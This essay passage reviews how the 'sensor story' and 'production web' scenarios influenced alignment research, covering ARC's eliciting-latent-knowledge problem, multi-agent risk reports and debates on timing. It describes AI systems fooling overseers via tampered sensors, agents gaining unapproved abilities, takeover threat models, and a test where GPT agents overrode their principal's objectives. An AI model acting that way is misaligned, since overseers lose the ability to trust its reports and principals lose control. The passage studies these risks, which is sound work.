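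The stories may have had more effect on newcomers. The LessWrong reviewer who praised Critch's post had made everyone they had mentored on alignment study it, even though they found some of its assumptions unconvincing. In the 2019 round, Habryka also recommended $20,000 for a writer to try a novel about existential risk, because he thought fiction was good at attracting talented people and giving them a shared language. He thought it was generally worse at evaluating ideas carefully, especially when the evaluation depends on data. Christiano's and Critch's stories have some of the same strengths and the same weakness, because they can bring people into a field without giving them much evidence that its central worry is correct.

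### The problem of tampered sensors

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and its first major research problem closely resembles the end of the sensor story. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. If it predicts a picture of the diamond, the diamond may be there, or somebody may have tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. To predict the picture so well, the system probably had to work out which of these would happen. ARC calls the problem of getting it to tell people which it was "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

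Asking the system whether the diamond is safe and rewarding it for correct answers may not teach it to report what it knows. As the table shows, the system may instead predict what a person watching the cameras would believe.

| What happens | What the cameras show | Answer from the system that reports what it knows | Answer from the system that predicts people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
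| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | Stolen | Safe |

In the first two cases, people can check the answers, but both systems answer correctly, so the rewards can't favor the honest one. In the third case, people believe the cameras and would reward the wrong answer.

Adding sensors is a natural remedy, and the people in Christiano's story try it on a huge scale. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers whether other sensors or experiments, perhaps designed with an AI system's help, would reveal that something was wrong. For each such approach, Christiano gives one or two cases that he thinks would defeat it. Another idea is to look inside the system and check whether it predicts a picture of the diamond for the usual reason, that the diamond is there. If a different internal process produces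 the same prediction, people should be suspicious even though the picture looks normal.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC called ELK the focus of its current research and invited outsiders to suggest solutions. It said the problem was unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy its researchers had thought of, they could describe a system that would give clearly bad answers to simple questions despite having the information to answer them correctly. They did not claim that such systems would necessarily arise in practice.

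ARC's main report on ELK, whose opening Oregon State University reproduced in a notice for a talk, begins with a motivating example in which tampered cameras show happy people whatever is really happening, as in the sensor story. But Christiano wrote the story and led the research, so both probably came from a worry he already had. The story is good evidence of what he was thinking about in 2021 but much weaker evidence that it changed the research program.

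The case for working on ELK also depends on far fewer assumptions about the future than the story does. A bank that used AI to guard a vault would want honest answers from it even if competition were mild and every government worked well. Researchers can therefore think the problem is important while doubting that people will permanently lose control.

### Work on groups of AI agents

Critch's research program came before his story. *ARCHES*, which he wrote with David Krueger, appeared in 2020, and later that year he published a post recommending research on applications with many AI systems and stakeholders. He introduced the production web as a sequel to that post, to supply the concrete extinction scenarios it lacked. By then Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers had also published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Critch praised as the kind of crossover he wanted. So the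 growth of the field after 2021 can't simply be credited to his story.

By 2026 companies were using groups of AI agents, which made the need to study them more immediate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give this as their motivation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government. They expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with the agents of customers and suppliers, and warn of failures that no single organization's controls can address.

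They distinguish three settings by how much common authority exists. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can change or stop any of them. If it puts an agent into a marketplace with other firms, it can enforce only what the members have agreed. On the open internet, its agent may meet unknown agents, and nobody governs the whole. The company holds fewer of the necessary controls in each successive setting, and in the last they depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

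This is close to Critch's view that fixing each system separately isn't enough. Reid and colleagues also mention groups of agents that replicate, capture shared infrastructure or gain unapproved abilities. But they came to the subject from business needs and the general literature on AI safety, including the *International AI Safety Report*. They also leave out failures caused by people who break the agreed rules. In the production web, people often create the danger themselves, for example when a board stops meeting its automated chief executive to save time.

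The 2026 experiments on teams of agents also test something like Critch's claim. They would probably have happened anyway, since a company that assigns nine agents to a program wants to know why they do worse than one. Critch deserves credit for forecasting this field, whether or not he helped create it.

### Closer study of the scenarios

The stories had a clearer effect on research about the stories themselves. Clarke, for example, spent 70 hours studying the 2019 essay. The 2020 survey found that researchers disagreed about the scenarios and had little confidence in their answers. When Clarke and his colleagues published the results in 2021, they recommended investigating the scenarios further. That September, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared several takeover scenarios by how fast AI improves, how many systems hold power and how well aligned those systems are.

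DeepMind's alignment team, which included Shah, reviewed the literature on such threat models in November 2022 and linked to both the 2019 essay and Critch's story. The team sorted the scenarios by technical cause and by route to catastrophe, which could be a misaligned system seeking power or the interaction of many systems. Its members agreed that a misaligned system would seek power. That focus is reasonable for a team that trains and tests models, but it left the production web outside the team's main work.

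This research made the scenarios clearer and showed what each of them assumes, but it did much less to establish how likely those assumptions are. For example, the production web needs strong competition and the sensor story needs deceptive systems, and there is still no good estimate of how likely either condition is. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, a major funder, was still inviting researchers to investigate in depth whether a particular threat model was plausible, though it set a high bar for this category of work and doubted that more of it would be easy. The examination that Clarke and his colleagues had asked for was therefore only partly done.

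### Whether the work came too early

Richard Ngo complained that the case for a slow catastrophe rested on half a blog post and one follow-up. His complaint matters for research priorities as well as for judging how likely such a catastrophe is, because a field can attract money and researchers before anyone has checked its main argument, and those researchers are then unlikely to be its harshest critics.

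Robin Hanson thought that large efforts would be premature even if the argument were right. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he described years of debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over the fear that a small AI system would improve itself and take over the world within days. He had since heard many people say they were less worried about this but had new worries just as serious. He struggled to see which of these could justify big efforts right away, since people would know far more about powerful AI later, and he made the same point by comparing them to worrying about cars in the year 1000.

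The usual reply is that early work is cheap compared with what it might save. Suppose a $1 million project has a 5 percent chance of saving $50 million of later work, because it might apply to the kind of AI that people eventually build. The expected saving is $2.5 million, so the project is worth funding even though it will probably be useless. This reasoning wouldn't justify spending $40 million for the same expected saving. Hanson was objecting to big early efforts, and the reply defends small ones, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

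Hanson could answer that starting now should be compared with waiting. If people knew enough in ten years to raise the project's chance of success to 50 percent, the expected saving would be $25 million. Starting early would then be better only if waiting left too little time or if later researchers needed the early results. Open Philanthropy argues similarly, noting that fundamental research in any field often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques. It wants methods that would work on systems much more capable than people. If those systems arrive soon after the details become clear, research that starts only then may come too late.

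Events have supported the reply on timing. Hanson called for patience in 2019, but ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and by 2023 researchers could study his subject on real AI systems. That year, two researchers, Phelps and Ranson, agreed in a comment under his post that people should look for empirical evidence of safety problems, and said they had begun to test language models as agents. In a simple online shopping task, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. The GPT-3.5 agents adjusted more subtly when the two sides' information changed.

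His objection remains stronger for some of the research Critch proposed. Engineers can test today whether an agent deceives its user or whether a team ignores a danger. It is much harder to say what rules an economy of fully automated companies would need, because nobody knows what those companies will own, how they will trade or who will be able to switch them off. Detailed rules written now might fit them badly. Small studies of how agents bargain and share resources are easier to justify, since they are cheap and already useful to companies that use such agents.
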